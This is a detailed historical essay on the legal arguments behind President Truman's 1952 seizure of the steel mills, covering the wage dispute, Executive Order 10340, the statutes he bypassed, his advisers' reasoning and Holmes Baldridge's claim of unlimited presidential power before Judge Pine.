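# The Truman administration's legal arguments for seizing the steel mills in 1952

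## The steel dispute of 1952 and the seizure order

On 8 April 1952, a few hours before a nationwide strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the American steel industry. Truman did not rely on any statute. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The mills then went back to their owners, and the workers walked out.

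### The dispute over wages and prices

American troops had been fighting in Korea since the summer of 1950. That December, with China now in the war, Truman proclaimed a national emergency, and the country began to rearm so fast that officials feared runaway inflation. Congress had already passed the Defense Production Act, under which federal agencies capped prices and wages. The Office of Price Stabilization, headed by Ellis Arnall, limited what companies could charge, and the Wage Stabilization Board, whose members came from labor, industry and the public, limited the raises employers could give. Truman had also authorized the Board, by executive order, to investigate labor disputes that threatened defense production and to recommend terms, though neither side had to accept them.

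The United Steelworkers of America's contracts expired on 31 December 1951. On 1 November the union gave notice that it wanted higher pay and better conditions, and by 10 December its demands had grown from 22 to about 100, according to the companies' lawyer, John W. Davis. The union's lawyers, Goldberg, Harris and colleagues (1952), say in *Brief for the United Steelworkers of America, CIO as Amicus Curiae* that the companies offered nothing (an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", is an outsider who files arguments in someone else's case). The government's Supreme Court brief, the *Brief for Petitioner* of May 1952, quotes a similar complaint from the Board's chairman, that there had been "virtually no bargaining."

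On 22 December, after federal mediators had failed and nine days before a planned strike, Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board. The Board's rules required the union to postpone the strike while the case was pending, and the union had reasons to refuse. If Truman had instead gone to court under the labor laws, a judge could have stopped the strike for 80 days, but the union could then have struck for its full demands, with no official board having reduced them. The union took five days to agree to a short delay, and a special convention of 2,500 delegates then debated for two days before agreeing to a longer one. The union postponed the strike again on 21 February and in late March. By 8 April it had delayed the strike for 99 days.

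A panel of the Board held hearings in Washington and New York from 10 January to 16 February, and on 20 March the Board sent Truman its recommendations. The public and labor members agreed on them, and the industry members dissented. The union accepted the recommendations but the companies did not, and on 4 April the union gave the required 96 hours' notice of a strike at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

The steel companies' quarrel was at least as much with the price office as with the union over wages. Arnall testified that the companies had told him they did not oppose the wage increase in principle. They wanted a price increase to go with it, and he would not grant one large enough. Goldberg and his colleagues devoted a section of their brief to this point, arguing that the companies had let a strike come on to force the government's hand. Arnall and the union both had an interest in describing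 the dispute this way, but the sworn evidence of U.S. Steel, the largest producer, also supports this account. One of its main grievances was that the government meant to raise its wages and refuse to raise its prices.

### What the raise would have cost

The Board proposed raising wages by 12.5 cents an hour from 1 January 1952, another 2.5 cents from 1 July, and a further 2.5 cents from 1 January 1953. It also recommended six paid holidays a year, three weeks' vacation after 15 years of service instead of 25, higher premiums for evening and night shifts, extra pay for Sundays, and a union shop, in which workers must join the union to keep their jobs.

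John Stephens, U.S. Steel's vice president for industrial relations, estimated the cost of the wage increase in an affidavit. He included overtime, vacation pay, payroll taxes and pensions, which all rise with the hourly rate. With the other benefits added, the total was about $100 million for 1952 and $141 million for 1953, or nearly 30 cents for each hour worked. He then doubled these figures, arguing that whenever steel wages had risen in the past, the prices of what U.S. Steel bought from other industries had gone up by a similar amount.

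The price office instead asked how much extra cost the industry could take on before it qualified for a price increase. Under its general standard, an industry qualified only when its profits fell below 85 percent of what it had earned in the best three years from 1946 to 1949. For steel those years were 1947 to 1949, when the industry earned an average of $843 million a year, an 18.5 percent return on the owners' investment. Eighty-five percent of that rate is 15.7 percent, which came to $936 million on the owners' current investment. The industry earned $1,918 million in 1951, $982 million above that threshold, and Arnall told a Senate committee on 16 April that it could absorb cost increases of that size.

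Stephens's figure covers one company and Arnall's covers all of them, so they don't contradict each other. But the industry's bill would have had to reach almost ten times U.S. Steel's to use up Arnall's margin, which is hard to believe because U.S. Steel was the industry's biggest company, with more than 200,000 employees. Even on the doubled estimate, the multiple is about five. The companies could fairly object to the word "absorb," because on this test steel could lose about half of its 1951 profits and still have no claim to a general price increase.

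In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* on the night of the seizure, Truman (1952) made the same calculation per ton, putting the industry's profit at $19.50 and the cost of the Board's recommendations at $4 or $5. The price-control law already entitled the companies to a price increase of nearly $3 a ton, which would leave them a profit of $17 or $18 after the raise, compared with a little over $11 in the three years before the war. The companies were asking for a $12 increase. Truman called that "about the most outrageous thing I ever heard of" and warned that if steel got it, he did not see how the government could hold down prices in any other industry.

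### Executive Order 10340

The order that Truman signed on 8 April opens with nine "whereas" paragraphs. They cover the 1950 emergency, the fighting in Korea, and the need for steel in weapons, the atomic energy program and the civilian economy. They then describe the failure of bargaining and of the Board's efforts, and end with Truman's finding that a stoppage would "immediately jeopardize and imperil our national defense." The lawsuit centered on the next sentence, in which Truman said that his authority came from the country's Constitution and laws and from his two roles, President and Commander in Chief. He cited no particular law.

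No statute authorized the order, so it had to rest on inherent power. This is power said to come from the presidency itself, or from Article II of the Constitution (which creates the presidency) read as a whole, rather than from a statute or a specific clause.

The first of the order's seven numbered clauses directed Sawyer to take possession of the plants and other property of the listed companies, or as much of it as he thought the national defense required, and to operate them. Davis counted 85 names on the list. The full text in the Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952) lists U.S. Steel and a dozen of its affiliates, Bethlehem, Republic and Youngstown, along with firms that most people would not think of as steelmakers, such as Borg-Warner and the Stanley Works of Connecticut. The second clause allowed Sawyer to act through anyone he chose, including private persons, and directed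 all federal agencies to cooperate.

Clause three, the most forceful, gave Sawyer the power to set "terms and conditions of employment" in the seized plants, so he could put the Board's raise into effect over the companies' objections. Workers kept their right to bargain and act together, but only so far as this did not interfere with production, which ruled out a strike.

Under the next two clauses, unless Sawyer decided otherwise, existing managers were to carry on, collecting and spending money in their companies' names, and the companies could keep paying dividends and interest. The sixth clause required Sawyer to return a plant once he judged that the national defense no longer required him to hold it and that it would keep running. The seventh let him issue regulations and delegate his powers.

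Sawyer carried this out the same night by issuing his own order and sending each company a telegram that made its president "Operating Manager" for the United States. Each president was to fly the American flag over the premises. Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel replied that he would serve under protest, and that his company's lawyers believed neither Sawyer nor the President had authority to take its property. The transcript of oral argument in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) shows that Davis read this reply to the Supreme Court a month later. He also read the instruction about the flag, which he conceded "would not seriously impair the rights of anybody."

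For a day or two, little changed in the mills except the flags. But the seizure order also covered wages. On 20 April Sawyer said on television that there would "certainly be some wage increases," and three days later he asked the head of the Economic Stabilization Agency, which oversaw wage and price controls, to draft them. The companies would have to pay for the increases from their own accounts, and Truman hoped the threat alone would push them to settle.

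The order has no clause on payment for the use of the mills. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation." The government must therefore pay the owner a fair price, normally the market value, and a court sets the amount if the two sides can't agree. One issue in the lawsuit was whether the companies could collect compensation if the seizure was illegal.

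### The statutes Truman did not use

The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, passed over Franklin Roosevelt's veto, expressly allowed the president to seize a plant when a stoppage threatened the war effort, but it required the government to keep the wages and terms already in force. That power had lapsed by the middle of 1947. In April 1952, three other laws gave Truman some options.

The Taft-Hartley Act was the obvious one, a general labor law that Congress had passed in 1947 over Truman's own veto. Its emergency provisions work in steps:

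1. The President concludes that an actual or threatened strike affects all or a substantial part of an industry and would imperil the national health or safety. He appoints a board of inquiry, which reports on the facts and may not recommend a settlement.
2. With the report in hand, he can direct the Attorney General to ask a federal court for an injunction, a court order that commands someone to do a thing or to stop doing it. Disobeying one is contempt of court.
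3. If the judge agrees that the strike meets the same two tests, the injunction stops it and the parties go on bargaining.
4. After 60 days the board reports again, including the employers' last offer. Within 15 more days the workers vote on that offer in secret, and officials have another five to certify the result.
5. On the eightieth day the injunction ends. If there is still no settlement the union may strike, and the President reports to Congress.

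None of these steps allowed the government to take over a plant. Congress had considered adding that power in 1947 and voted it down, which counted against Truman when the justices ruled.

Truman gave two main reasons for not using the Taft-Hartley Act. He said that a board of inquiry would need a week or two, during which the mills would be shut, and that the union had already waited 99 days, longer than any judge could have made it wait. Goldberg and his colleagues added that no union would submit to the Wage Stabilization Board again if doing so led to an injunction against it. Davis answered the point about delay with two examples. In a longshoremen's strike, the President appointed a board on the first day, the board held its hearing on the second and reported on the third, and an injunction was in force on the fourth. In a strike in the non-ferrous metals industry, the process took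 five days.

Davis seems to have had the slightly better argument. Going by his fastest example, a board appointed on 4 April, when the union gave notice, could have led to an injunction before the strike deadline. By the evening of 8 April it was too late for that, and Truman was right that the furnaces would have gone cold for at least some days. The argument from fairness is stronger, but it concerns whether using the act was wise and doesn't show that the act was unavailable.

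Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the military draft law, let the President place compulsory orders with manufacturers for goods that the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission needed. If a company refused or failed to fill an order, the government could take possession of the plant, run it, and pay fair compensation. A separate paragraph required steel producers to set aside part of their output for defense orders, also under threat of seizure. The section has no provision on strikes, and its powers apply only after an order has been placed. Youngstown Sheet & Tube stated in its complaint that neither the President nor any agency had ever placed an order with it under section 18.

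Title II of the Defense Production Act let the President requisition movable goods needed for national defense, with compensation. For land and buildings, Congress had narrowed the power in 1951 to condemnation, the ordinary process in which the government goes to court to acquire real estate and a judge or jury sets the price. A steel mill is mostly real estate, and the seizure list named 85 companies. In the Supreme Court, the government called condemnation "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis, and it conceded that Truman had not met the conditions of either seizure statute.

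### Truman's appeals to Congress

On the morning of 9 April, Truman sent Congress a message explaining that he found government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" but had chosen it because a shutdown or a large price increase would have been worse (Truman Library, 1952). He wrote that Congress might prefer some other course and that this was for Congress to decide. He suggested that a law setting terms for the government's operation of the mills "might be very desirable," but said he saw no need for immediate action and would carry on if Congress did nothing.

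Truman wrote again, less patiently, on 21 April, while the Senate was debating spending-bill amendments that would have cut off money for running the mills. In the letter, also published by the Truman Library (1952), he conceded that Congress could reject what he had done, but insisted that it "should do more than simply tell me what I should not do" and should pass a law that dealt with the dispute. He repeated his case against Taft-Hartley and added that an injunction would hold the workers to their old wages for another 80 days, which the companies would welcome. He also warned that if the Communists attacked in Korea that spring, the outcome might depend on whether the mills had kept running.

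Between the seizure and 5 May, members of Congress introduced more than twenty bills and resolutions about it, according to the list in the government's brief, but none became law. In his opinion for the Court on 2 June, Justice Hugo Black mentioned Truman's two messages and then wrote, "Congress has taken no action." Eight days later, with the strike under way, Truman asked a joint session of Congress for legislation. The Senate rejected a proposal similar to his by 47 votes to 32, according to the Truman Library's *President Truman's Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* (1952), and rejected two other seizure proposals.

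## The legal advice Truman received before the seizure

The broadest official endorsement of Truman's theory was three years old by April 1952. Early in 1949 the Senate labor committee was considering whether to repeal the Taft-Hartley Act, which raised the question of how a president would stop a crippling strike if its emergency injunctions disappeared. Tom Clark, then Attorney General, wrote to the committee that a president needed no special law for this. In a passage that St. Clair and Gugin (2002), in *Chief Justice Fred M. Vinson of Kentucky*, quote, Clark called the president's inherent power to deal with national emergencies "exceedingly great." Preis (1949), writing in the Trotskyist press that month, reported that Truman approved the letter at a press conference on 4 February and had no objection to Congress spelling the power out. (St. Clair and Gugin date the letter to 1947,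 but Preis was covering it as news.)

Opponents on the right and the far left attacked the claim at once. Senator Robert Taft, co-sponsor of the Taft-Hartley Act, said that Clark was "certainly wrong" and that he knew of no inherent right to get injunctions in an emergency. Green (1949), another Trotskyist writer, thought Clark's position had given the Republicans the stronger side of the debate. She recalled that in 1946 Truman had at least asked Congress for the power to draft striking railroad workers into the army, and warned that a president with undefined inherent powers might not have to ask.

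The letter was weak legal support for seizing a steel mill. Clark relied on the coal dispute of 1946, in which the government seized the mines and the Supreme Court later upheld an injunction against the miners' union for striking. But Truman had seized those mines under the War Labor Disputes Act, which had since lapsed, and St. Clair and Gugin suggest that he overlooked this in 1952. Clark was also writing about injunctions, which a president must persuade a judge to grant. A seizure takes effect without a judge's approval, and the owner has to go to court to challenge it.

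Truman still had reasons to find the advice reassuring. Clark had joined the Supreme Court later in 1949, and Truman had also appointed three other justices, Fred Vinson, Harold Burton and Sherman Minton. St. Clair and Gugin think this gave Truman good grounds to expect a win, although Clark voted against him.

The letter also matched what Truman already believed. Hechler (2003), in *Presidential Power and Truman's Seizure of the Steel Mills*, drew on his years as a White House aide to argue that the seizure followed from Truman's settled view of the office. He quotes Theodore Roosevelt's stewardship theory, under which a president may do whatever the nation needs unless the Constitution or a law forbids it. In 1951 Truman had insisted that he could send troops to Europe without congressional approval, and he had prevailed, though no court ever ruled on it. Because Roosevelt accepted that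 Congress could restrict the president by law, his theory leaves open whether Congress had done so when it passed Taft-Hartley and voted down a power to seize plants.

### The White House staff and the empty office at Justice

Two White House offices worked on the steel dispute. John Steelman, the Assistant to the President, handled wages, prices and mobilization, and Charles Murphy, the President's counsel, handled legal questions and speeches. This description comes from Harold Enarson, Steelman's aide for labor disputes, in the *Harold L. Enarson Oral History Interview* (Geselbracht, Sowell and colleagues, 1997). Enarson remembered that the two chiefs got on well, but their assistants shared information uneasily and with some hidden jealousy.

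The clearest legal warning came from Milton Kayle, a young lawyer who worked for Murphy and for David Stowe, Truman's assistant for labor matters. In *A View from the Inside*, Kayle (2003) recalled that on 1 April, a week before the seizure, he sent Stowe a memorandum pointing out its "questionable legal basis." He concluded that Truman and his advisers clearly knew they might lose in the Supreme Court. That goes a little further than his evidence, because the memorandum was addressed to Stowe and Truman may not have heard about it. Kayle was also writing half a century later, in an essay defending Truman against the charge of recklessness, and proof that the staff had seen the risk helped his case.

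By his account, the staff went ahead because they expected the companies to ask for an injunction and a judge to decide that request by comparing harms. The judge would weigh the loss of steel in wartime against the companies' financial losses, which the government could measure by keeping separate books while the managers ran the mills, and could then repay. A judge who reasoned this way would refuse the injunction without asking whether the seizure was constitutional. If the case reached the Supreme Court, Truman and his senior staff thought they would win. Maeva Marcus's *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (1977), the standard history, also describes them as confident that the courts would uphold the seizure, in a passage quoted by the Independent Institute, a think tank.

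The Attorney General would normally have examined a plan like this, but the post was vacant after J. Howard McGrath left on 3 April following a quarrel over corruption investigations. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 343* (1952), which covers that spring, lists both McGrath and his successor, James McGranery, who took over in late May, after the justices had heard the steel case. In between, Solicitor General Philip Perlman, who normally represented the government in the Supreme Court, also ran the Justice Department.

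It is hard to say how much the vacancy mattered. Clark had endorsed inherent power as Attorney General, and Perlman later defended the seizure before the Supreme Court, so a permanent Attorney General might well have given Truman the same advice. But an Attorney General, as a cabinet member with his own standing, would have been in a stronger position to tell the president no than Kayle, a junior aide writing to another aide.

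### Why the staff rejected each statute

According to St. Clair and Gugin, Truman and his advisers debated the alternatives at length but spent little of that time on Taft-Hartley. Korman, in a Robert H. Jackson Center primer on the case, concludes that they never seriously considered it.

The reasons were mostly political. Unions hated the Taft-Hartley Act, and Truman had made his veto of it a major issue in the 1948 campaign, which he believed labor had won for him. Another presidential election was seven months off. Some of the staff also had a history with the act. Enarson, for example, had helped draft the veto message. He later thought Truman's ties to the Democratic Party had made the veto certain, whatever the bill's merits.

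Fairness to the union, which had already waited 99 days, was a separate and better consideration. Truman's advisers thought the pressure to settle should fall on the companies, which had rejected the Board's recommendations. According to Annenberg Classroom, a civics-education project, Truman also believed the owners were using the war to hold wages down.

Kayle also describes a tactical motive. The staff wanted the industry to know it could not sit back and wait for the government to invoke Taft-Hartley. An employer who expects a judge to stop a strike has little reason to improve its offer. The staff's practical objection to Taft-Hartley was that an injunction protected production for only 80 days.

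None of these reasons legally prevented Truman from using Taft-Hartley, which was in force and covered the situation. In 1948 he had directed Clark to seek injunctions under it against threatened strikes and lockouts in the maritime industry. A president may properly weigh politics, fairness and leverage when choosing among lawful tools. But opponents could use all three against Truman in court, because they suggested that Congress had provided a remedy and he had simply preferred another.

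Section 18 of the Selective Service Act posed a legal problem because, as the Truman Library notes, the steel companies were not defaulting on their orders. Truman already knew about the law and had written to Sawyer in July 1948 about using one of its subsections to reserve steel for the armed forces (Truman, 1948). To use Section 18 against a strike, officials would have had to place orders with the companies, wait for the mills to stop, and then argue that a company whose workers had walked out had "failed" in the sense Congress meant. Truman's advisers thought the seizure statutes were too complex or too slow, or doubted that they applied. These objections were fair on 4 April, when the union gave its strike notice, but weaker in January, when the contracts had already expired and officials had three months to place the orders.

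The Defense Production Act failed mainly on practical grounds, since condemning the mills in court would have taken too long.

The remaining possibility was to ask Congress for a seizure law. The staff considered this and rejected it for lack of time, which was again partly the administration's own doing. Asking was also risky. Members of Congress could have replied that Truman already had the Taft-Hartley Act, and if they had then refused him a seizure power, his claim to hold one anyway would have looked much worse.

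Inherent power seemed easy compared with these options. St. Clair and Gugin report that the advisers liked it because it would keep the mills running and prices under control while Truman continued to press for a settlement. He could use it without a board of inquiry, prior orders or a finding by a judge, and it had no expiry date.

Secretary Sawyer disliked having to carry out the seizure. Time had earlier said that he looked and talked like a businessman, a rare type in Truman's administration. Time's *Deadlock in Steel*, published after the seizure, describes him as a boss "singing the words & music" of the wage and price officials. He told a television audience that he hoped to return the mills soon, and he was reluctant to announce the wage increase. This is good evidence that he disliked the job, but not that he questioned its legality or said anything to Truman beforehand.

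### What Vinson reportedly told Truman

The most serious allegation about the advice is that Chief Justice Fred Vinson privately assured Truman that the seizure would be legal. Vinson was a close friend of Truman's and had been his Treasury Secretary before Truman put him on the Court in 1946. He wrote the dissent defending the seizure two months after the alleged assurance.

The story that Chief Justice Vinson advised Truman before the seizure comes from Robert Donovan's *Tumultuous Years* (1982), according to St. Clair and Gugin. Donovan wrote that John Snyder, Vinson's successor at the Treasury, argued strongly against the seizure, and that Truman replied that the Chief Justice had told him the way was clear. The book pointed to Snyder as the source, but Donovan refused to confirm this when reporters asked. Robert Ferrell, a Truman biographer, reported that Donovan acknowledged it after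 Snyder died. In 1986 Truman's daughter Margaret wrote in a book about her mother that her father had consulted Vinson, who told him the seizure was legal and the Court would uphold it.

No letter, diary entry or memorandum from 1952 supports any of this. Donovan's version relies on Snyder's memory, decades later, of what Truman told him Vinson had said. Margaret Truman's version would be separate evidence if she heard it from her father, but she may have followed Donovan's book, published four years earlier.

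St. Clair and Gugin give several reasons for doubt. Snyder and Vinson disliked each other, and Vinson had worked to keep Snyder out of jobs in the administration. Truman wrote a detailed account of the steel case that did not name Snyder among the people he consulted. Ferrell pointed out that Truman had studied law for two years and knew he could not properly take such advice from the Chief Justice. The last reason is weak because people often do things they know are improper.

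However, two of Vinson's law clerks from that time, Newton Minow and Howard Trienens, suspected that he had given the assurance, because the only time they saw him upset was over the Court's decision in this case. But he could have been upset at losing a case he cared about without having promised anyone the result.

An episode from 1948 offers evidence on both sides. Truman asked Vinson to go to Moscow and talk to Stalin. Vinson said that as Chief Justice he had to decline, but that he would go if Truman made it a presidential request, and Truman did. Truman was therefore willing to press his friend to go beyond a judge's role, and Vinson found it hard to refuse him. But Vinson also insisted that he would have to resign from the Court before going, because he thought justices should keep to their judicial duties. The trip never took place. Vinson might have been equally careful about giving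 a private legal opinion, or he might have thought of it as a chat with a friend. The story that he gave Truman one is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

If Vinson did privately tell Truman that the seizure would be upheld, he acted wrongly even by the looser habits of the time. The justices had declined to give presidents legal advice since 1793, when they turned down a list of questions from George Washington. A judge who has privately told one party that it will win has made up his mind before hearing the other, and the steel companies could not answer an argument they didn't know about. He also has a stake in the result, because ruling the other way would mean admitting that he had misled the President. Bruce Murphy, a scholar of judges' activities off the bench, has said that such advice could be criticized as inappropriate or unwise but not called unethical, because no ethical standard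 governed it. He also found many earlier examples. That is a reasonable defense against a charge of breaking a rule, but it does not address the unfairness to the companies.

Vinson's assurance would also have harmed Truman. Vinson had only one of the Court's nine votes, and in Donovan's account Truman used the assurance to dismiss the objections of Snyder, the only cabinet member whom anyone describes as arguing against the seizure.

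### What the advisers did not test

With or without Vinson's help, the plan depended on a prediction that a trial judge would not settle the constitutional question at the preliminary injunction stage, when a court decides only whether to stop the conduct until the case is over. Westwood, who represented some of the steel companies, recalled in a review of Marcus's book that lawyers on both sides thought such a ruling "most unlikely, not to say unthinkable". Judge David Pine made one three weeks after the seizure. Kayle still maintained in 2003 that nobody in the White House could have foreseen Pine's ruling. He may be right, but the staff had the 1 April memorandum and could have planned for a judge who shared its doubts.

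The staff also seem to have missed a conflict within the plan. To defeat an injunction, the government had to show that the seizure did the companies little harm beyond money it could repay. But it also had to make the companies fear what Sawyer would do to wages, so that they would settle, and the more seriously they took the threat, the more harm they could show a judge. Westwood explains that repayment would not have cured this harm because once Sawyer raised wages, the union would bargain from the higher figure from then on, even if the companies later won the case. Separate books could record the extra wages paid during the seizure, but they could not restore the companies' earlier bargaining position.

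The advisers also did not look hard at their own precedents. The government's list of earlier seizures began with Abraham Lincoln, who took over the railroad between Annapolis and Washington in 1861 without a statute. Westwood points out that Edwin Stanton, soon after becoming Secretary of War in January 1862, had a bill drafted to authorize the president to take over railroads, and that Congress quickly passed it. Stanton and the bill's Senate sponsor both maintained that Lincoln already had the power, but they wanted the law anyway. Westwood was a lawyer on the winning side, and he harshly calls Truman and his advisers "persistently blind" to what their position implied, but the history of the railroad bill is the same whichever side he represented. The precedent supports a president who acts first in an emergency and then gets a statute. It fits less well with a president who passes over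 the statutes he already has.

Kayle describes in some detail how the staff expected the lawsuit to go. He does not mention Congress's refusal in 1947 to include a seizure power in Taft-Hartley, or any discussion of how the government's lawyer should answer if a judge asked where inherent power ended.

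## The claim of unlimited power before Judge Pine

Late in the afternoon of Thursday, 24 April 1952, in the federal trial court in Washington, Judge David Pine asked Holmes Baldridge, an Assistant Attorney General appearing for Sawyer, where inherent power ended. Baldridge spoke for about forty minutes that day and another hour and a half on Friday morning, but most of what people remember of the government's case comes from a minute or two of his argument.

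Seven lawyers for the companies had already taken up most of Thursday. Theodore Kiendl, for U.S. Steel, asked only for an order forbidding Sawyer to change wages and working conditions, and was willing to leave the mills in government hands until a trial. Pine said he was astonished that Kiendl was asking him to find the seizure illegal and then let it continue. Bruce Bromley, for Bethlehem, said his client wanted "the whole hog," meaning the mills back, and most of the others agreed with him. Luther Day, for Republic, said Pine could freeze wages without finally deciding whether the seizure was lawful, since a serious doubt about the President's power would be enough. When Pine asked what anyone would argue at a later trial that they weren't arguing already, Day said he didn't know.

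Kiendl's narrow request had given the government a way to put off the constitutional question. When Pine asked, Baldridge said he opposed a freeze because running the plants was Sawyer's job for as long as the government held them. Baldridge later asked for a week to answer the companies' briefs, most of which had reached him the night before or that morning. Pine was willing to allow it if the government agreed to leave wages alone in the meantime, which he called the usual commitment, but Baldridge said he could not promise that.

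Both refusals made sense because the White House was using the threat of a raise to push the companies to settle. But they meant that Baldridge had to argue the largest question in the case almost at once, without time for a full written reply, before a judge who had promised to work on it day and night.

### "Its logical conclusion"

Baldridge first tried to keep Pine from deciding the constitutional question. He cited *Alma Motor Co. v. Timken* (1946), in which the Supreme Court repeated its rule that judges should not decide a constitutional question when some other ground will settle the case. He offered the balance of equities as that ground, the comparison of harms that Truman's staff had counted on to defeat an injunction. Pine doubted that the rule applied, because the companies had made only one claim, that Sawyer had acted without legal authority, and he thought he had to decide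 it.

With the court day nearly over, Pine asked for help on the question of power so that he could think about it overnight. Baldridge agreed that he relied on no statute. When Pine suggested that he also relied on no express constitutional power, Baldridge did not quite agree. He based the seizure on the first three sections of Article II "and whatever inherent, implied or residual powers may flow therefrom," and added that he did not want to argue about semantics. Section 1 vests the executive power in the President, section 2 makes him Commander in Chief, and section 3, in the Take Care Clause, requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

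The choice among those three adjectives mattered. An implied power is one that an officer reasonably needs to use a power expressly given to him, so the express power limits it. That morning, Pine had asked Bromley whether a president's implied powers, like Congress's, extend only to carrying out the express ones, and Bromley had said yes. A "residual" power has no express power to limit it. John Wilson, for Youngstown, doubted that the word "implied" appeared anywhere in the government's 69-page brief. By using all three words together, Baldridge avoided saying which kind of power he meant, then described the broadest kind.

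Baldridge argued that the President has a duty to act when a national emergency requires immediate action and no statute provides for it. He said Article II was sufficient for "any national emergency that might arise," in peace or in war. Pine asked whether that meant unlimited power in an emergency, and Baldridge replied that the President could take whatever action was necessary to meet it. Pine then asked whether the power was unlimited if the emergency was great. "I suppose if you carry it to its logical conclusion, that is true," Baldridge said, and then named two limits, the ballot box and impeachment. Pine asked whether the President also decided for himself that an emergency existed, so that the courts could not review even that. Baldridge said this was correct.

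Elections and impeachment, the two limits on presidential power that Baldridge named, would not have done much for a steel company. Truman had announced on 29 March that he would not run again, so in 1952 the voters could punish only his party. Impeachment and removal require a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate, and a mill owner would still have to get the mill back from the next president.

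Baldridge also did not mention on Thursday that Truman himself thought Congress could overrule him by passing a law. Truman's message of 9 April had shown this by leaving the choice of another course to Congress. Baldridge read Pine that passage on Friday morning to show how cooperative the President had been.

Baldridge's description of the power had the same difficulty. He had said that it arises when "there is no statutory provision" for the emergency, but Congress had already provided the Taft-Hartley Act, so by his own test the President might not have had the power. Baldridge answered on Friday that the act was optional. The House bill had said that the President "shall" use the act's procedure, the Senate's had said "may," and Congress had settled on "may." Baldridge also argued that Congress would not have put seizure powers into the Selective Service Act and the Defense Production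 Act if it had thought Taft-Hartley was the only remedy.

Baldridge was right that Truman did not have to use Taft-Hartley, but that does not mean a president who declines a remedy Congress has given him can invent another. The other two laws weaken the government's argument further, because they show that when Congress wanted a president to be able to take property, it wrote a procedure into law and attached conditions. Baldridge conceded that Truman had used neither law.

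Baldridge's claim about judicial review is harder to determine. Judges often accept a president's word that a danger exists. Even Charles Tuttle, who appeared for Armco and attacked the government's brief more fiercely than anyone, told Pine that courts generally leave an officer's judgment alone when he has a power and uses it honestly. Whether he has the power is a separate question, and by Friday Baldridge seemed to agree. He told Pine that a court should not choose among the President's remedies but should decide whether the one he took was "actually legal." This is hard to reconcile with what he said elsewhere, unless he meant that a court could declare the seizure illegal but do nothing to stop it.

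### An execution and a seized house

Earlier on Thursday afternoon, Baldridge had said that no court could restrain the President. Pine asked him to suppose that the President told Sawyer to take Baldridge into custody and have him executed in the morning. He asked whether any judge could step in, even by habeas corpus, the procedure that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Baldridge said he would have a remedy if a statute protected him. Pine asked which statute, and Baldridge could not recall one. Pine reminded him of the Fifth Amendment and gave him the night to think about it.

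Baldridge had better answers available. Congress had long before authorized federal judges to free prisoners held in violation of the Constitution, so the statute existed. The Fifth Amendment also treats life and property differently, since it allows the government to take property for public use if it pays. Baldridge could have said that the President may never order a summary execution but may take a steel mill and compensate the owner. This answer would have required him to admit that a judge can stop an official who is carrying out a president's orders. The companies would also have replied that Sawyer needed some law to act under, because the same amendment forbids taking property "without due process of law," but this would still have been a much better argument for Baldridge.

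Baldridge returned on Friday with *Ex parte Merryman*. In 1861 soldiers seized John Merryman at his house in Maryland and locked him in Fort McHenry on vague charges of treason. Lincoln had authorized the army to suspend habeas corpus, but Merryman's lawyers applied for a writ anyway, and Chief Justice Roger Taney held that the President had no power to suspend it. Taney then filed his opinion with the clerk and sent a copy to Lincoln, leaving him to decide what his constitutional duty required. Baldridge argued that Taney had believed a court had no power to enjoin the President.

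Pine had not read the case for years but remembered it better than the government's lawyer did. Taney had written that he could not overcome the army's physical force, but he had not denied the court's authority. *Merryman* was also an odd choice for the government because Taney had reviewed the actions of a president facing an actual rebellion and found them unlawful. The army's refusal to obey proves that a president can defy a judge, but it has no bearing on whether the judge may rule.

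Pine allowed that the execution might have been a hard example and offered an easier one. If the President declared that the public interest required Baldridge's house and sent an agent to put him out of it, could a court stop the agent? Baldridge said he would rather not answer "a case in that extremity." He said that the circumstances mattered and that nobody had denied the steel emergency was grave. He did not believe any president would use such unusual powers without thinking there was an extreme emergency. Pine asked, "Is that your conception of our Government?"

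On Baldridge's theory, seizing his house was no more extreme than seizing the mills. In either case, the President would have found that the nation needed the property, sent an official to take possession, and owed the owner compensation. To say that a court could protect the house, Baldridge had to distinguish it from the mills. The obvious distinction was that the country needed steel far more than it needed his house, but he had said the day before that no court could review the President's finding of an emergency. Saying that a court could not protect the house would have been consistent, but probably disastrous. He assured Pine that presidents would use the power sparingly, but that was a prediction about their character and did not answer Pine's question about the law.

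### The words missing from Article II

Pine then asked whether the government's powers came solely from the Constitution, and Baldridge said they did. When Pine asked whether the government was also limited to the powers the Constitution listed, Baldridge said that was true of Congress but not of the President. Pine asked if he had lately read *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which Chief Justice John Marshall described the federal government as one of enumerated powers. Pine then restated the theory in his own words, saying that when the people adopted the Constitution, they limited Congress and the courts but not the executive. Baldridge replied, "That is the way we read Article II."

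Baldridge based the argument on a difference in wording between Articles I and II. Article I gives Congress "All legislative Powers herein granted" and then lists them, while Article II gives the President "The executive Power" without the words "herein granted." Baldridge concluded that Congress has only the powers on its list, plus what it needs to carry them out, while the President has all executive power whether or not the Constitution mentions it. He treated the specific powers later in Article II as the main examples of that power, a reading he traced to Alexander Hamilton. He also compared the President's power to the right of self-defense, since both allow whatever the danger requires.

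Baldridge's starting point had some judicial support. Chief Justice William Howard Taft had remarked on the same difference in wording in *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Wilson admitted to Pine that some phrases in Taft's opinion helped the government. Pine's remark that he had never seen Baldridge's view in any authoritative opinion was therefore perhaps a little unfair about the starting point, but not about the conclusions Baldridge drew from it.

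In one of several replies from the companies' lawyers, Wilson pointed out that Article III, which creates the courts, does not contain the words "herein granted" either. If their absence gives the President unlimited executive power, it should also give judges unlimited judicial power, which would undermine the government's request that Pine not interfere. Yet Baldridge had just accepted Pine's summary, in which the Constitution limited the courts.

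Wilson had also taken Pine through Article II clause by clause on Thursday. Section 2 allows the President to demand written opinions from the heads of his departments. It is hard to see why the framers would have included that power if the opening sentence had already given him every executive power. Hamilton's idea that the list names only the principal powers does not explain this well, because this one is so minor.

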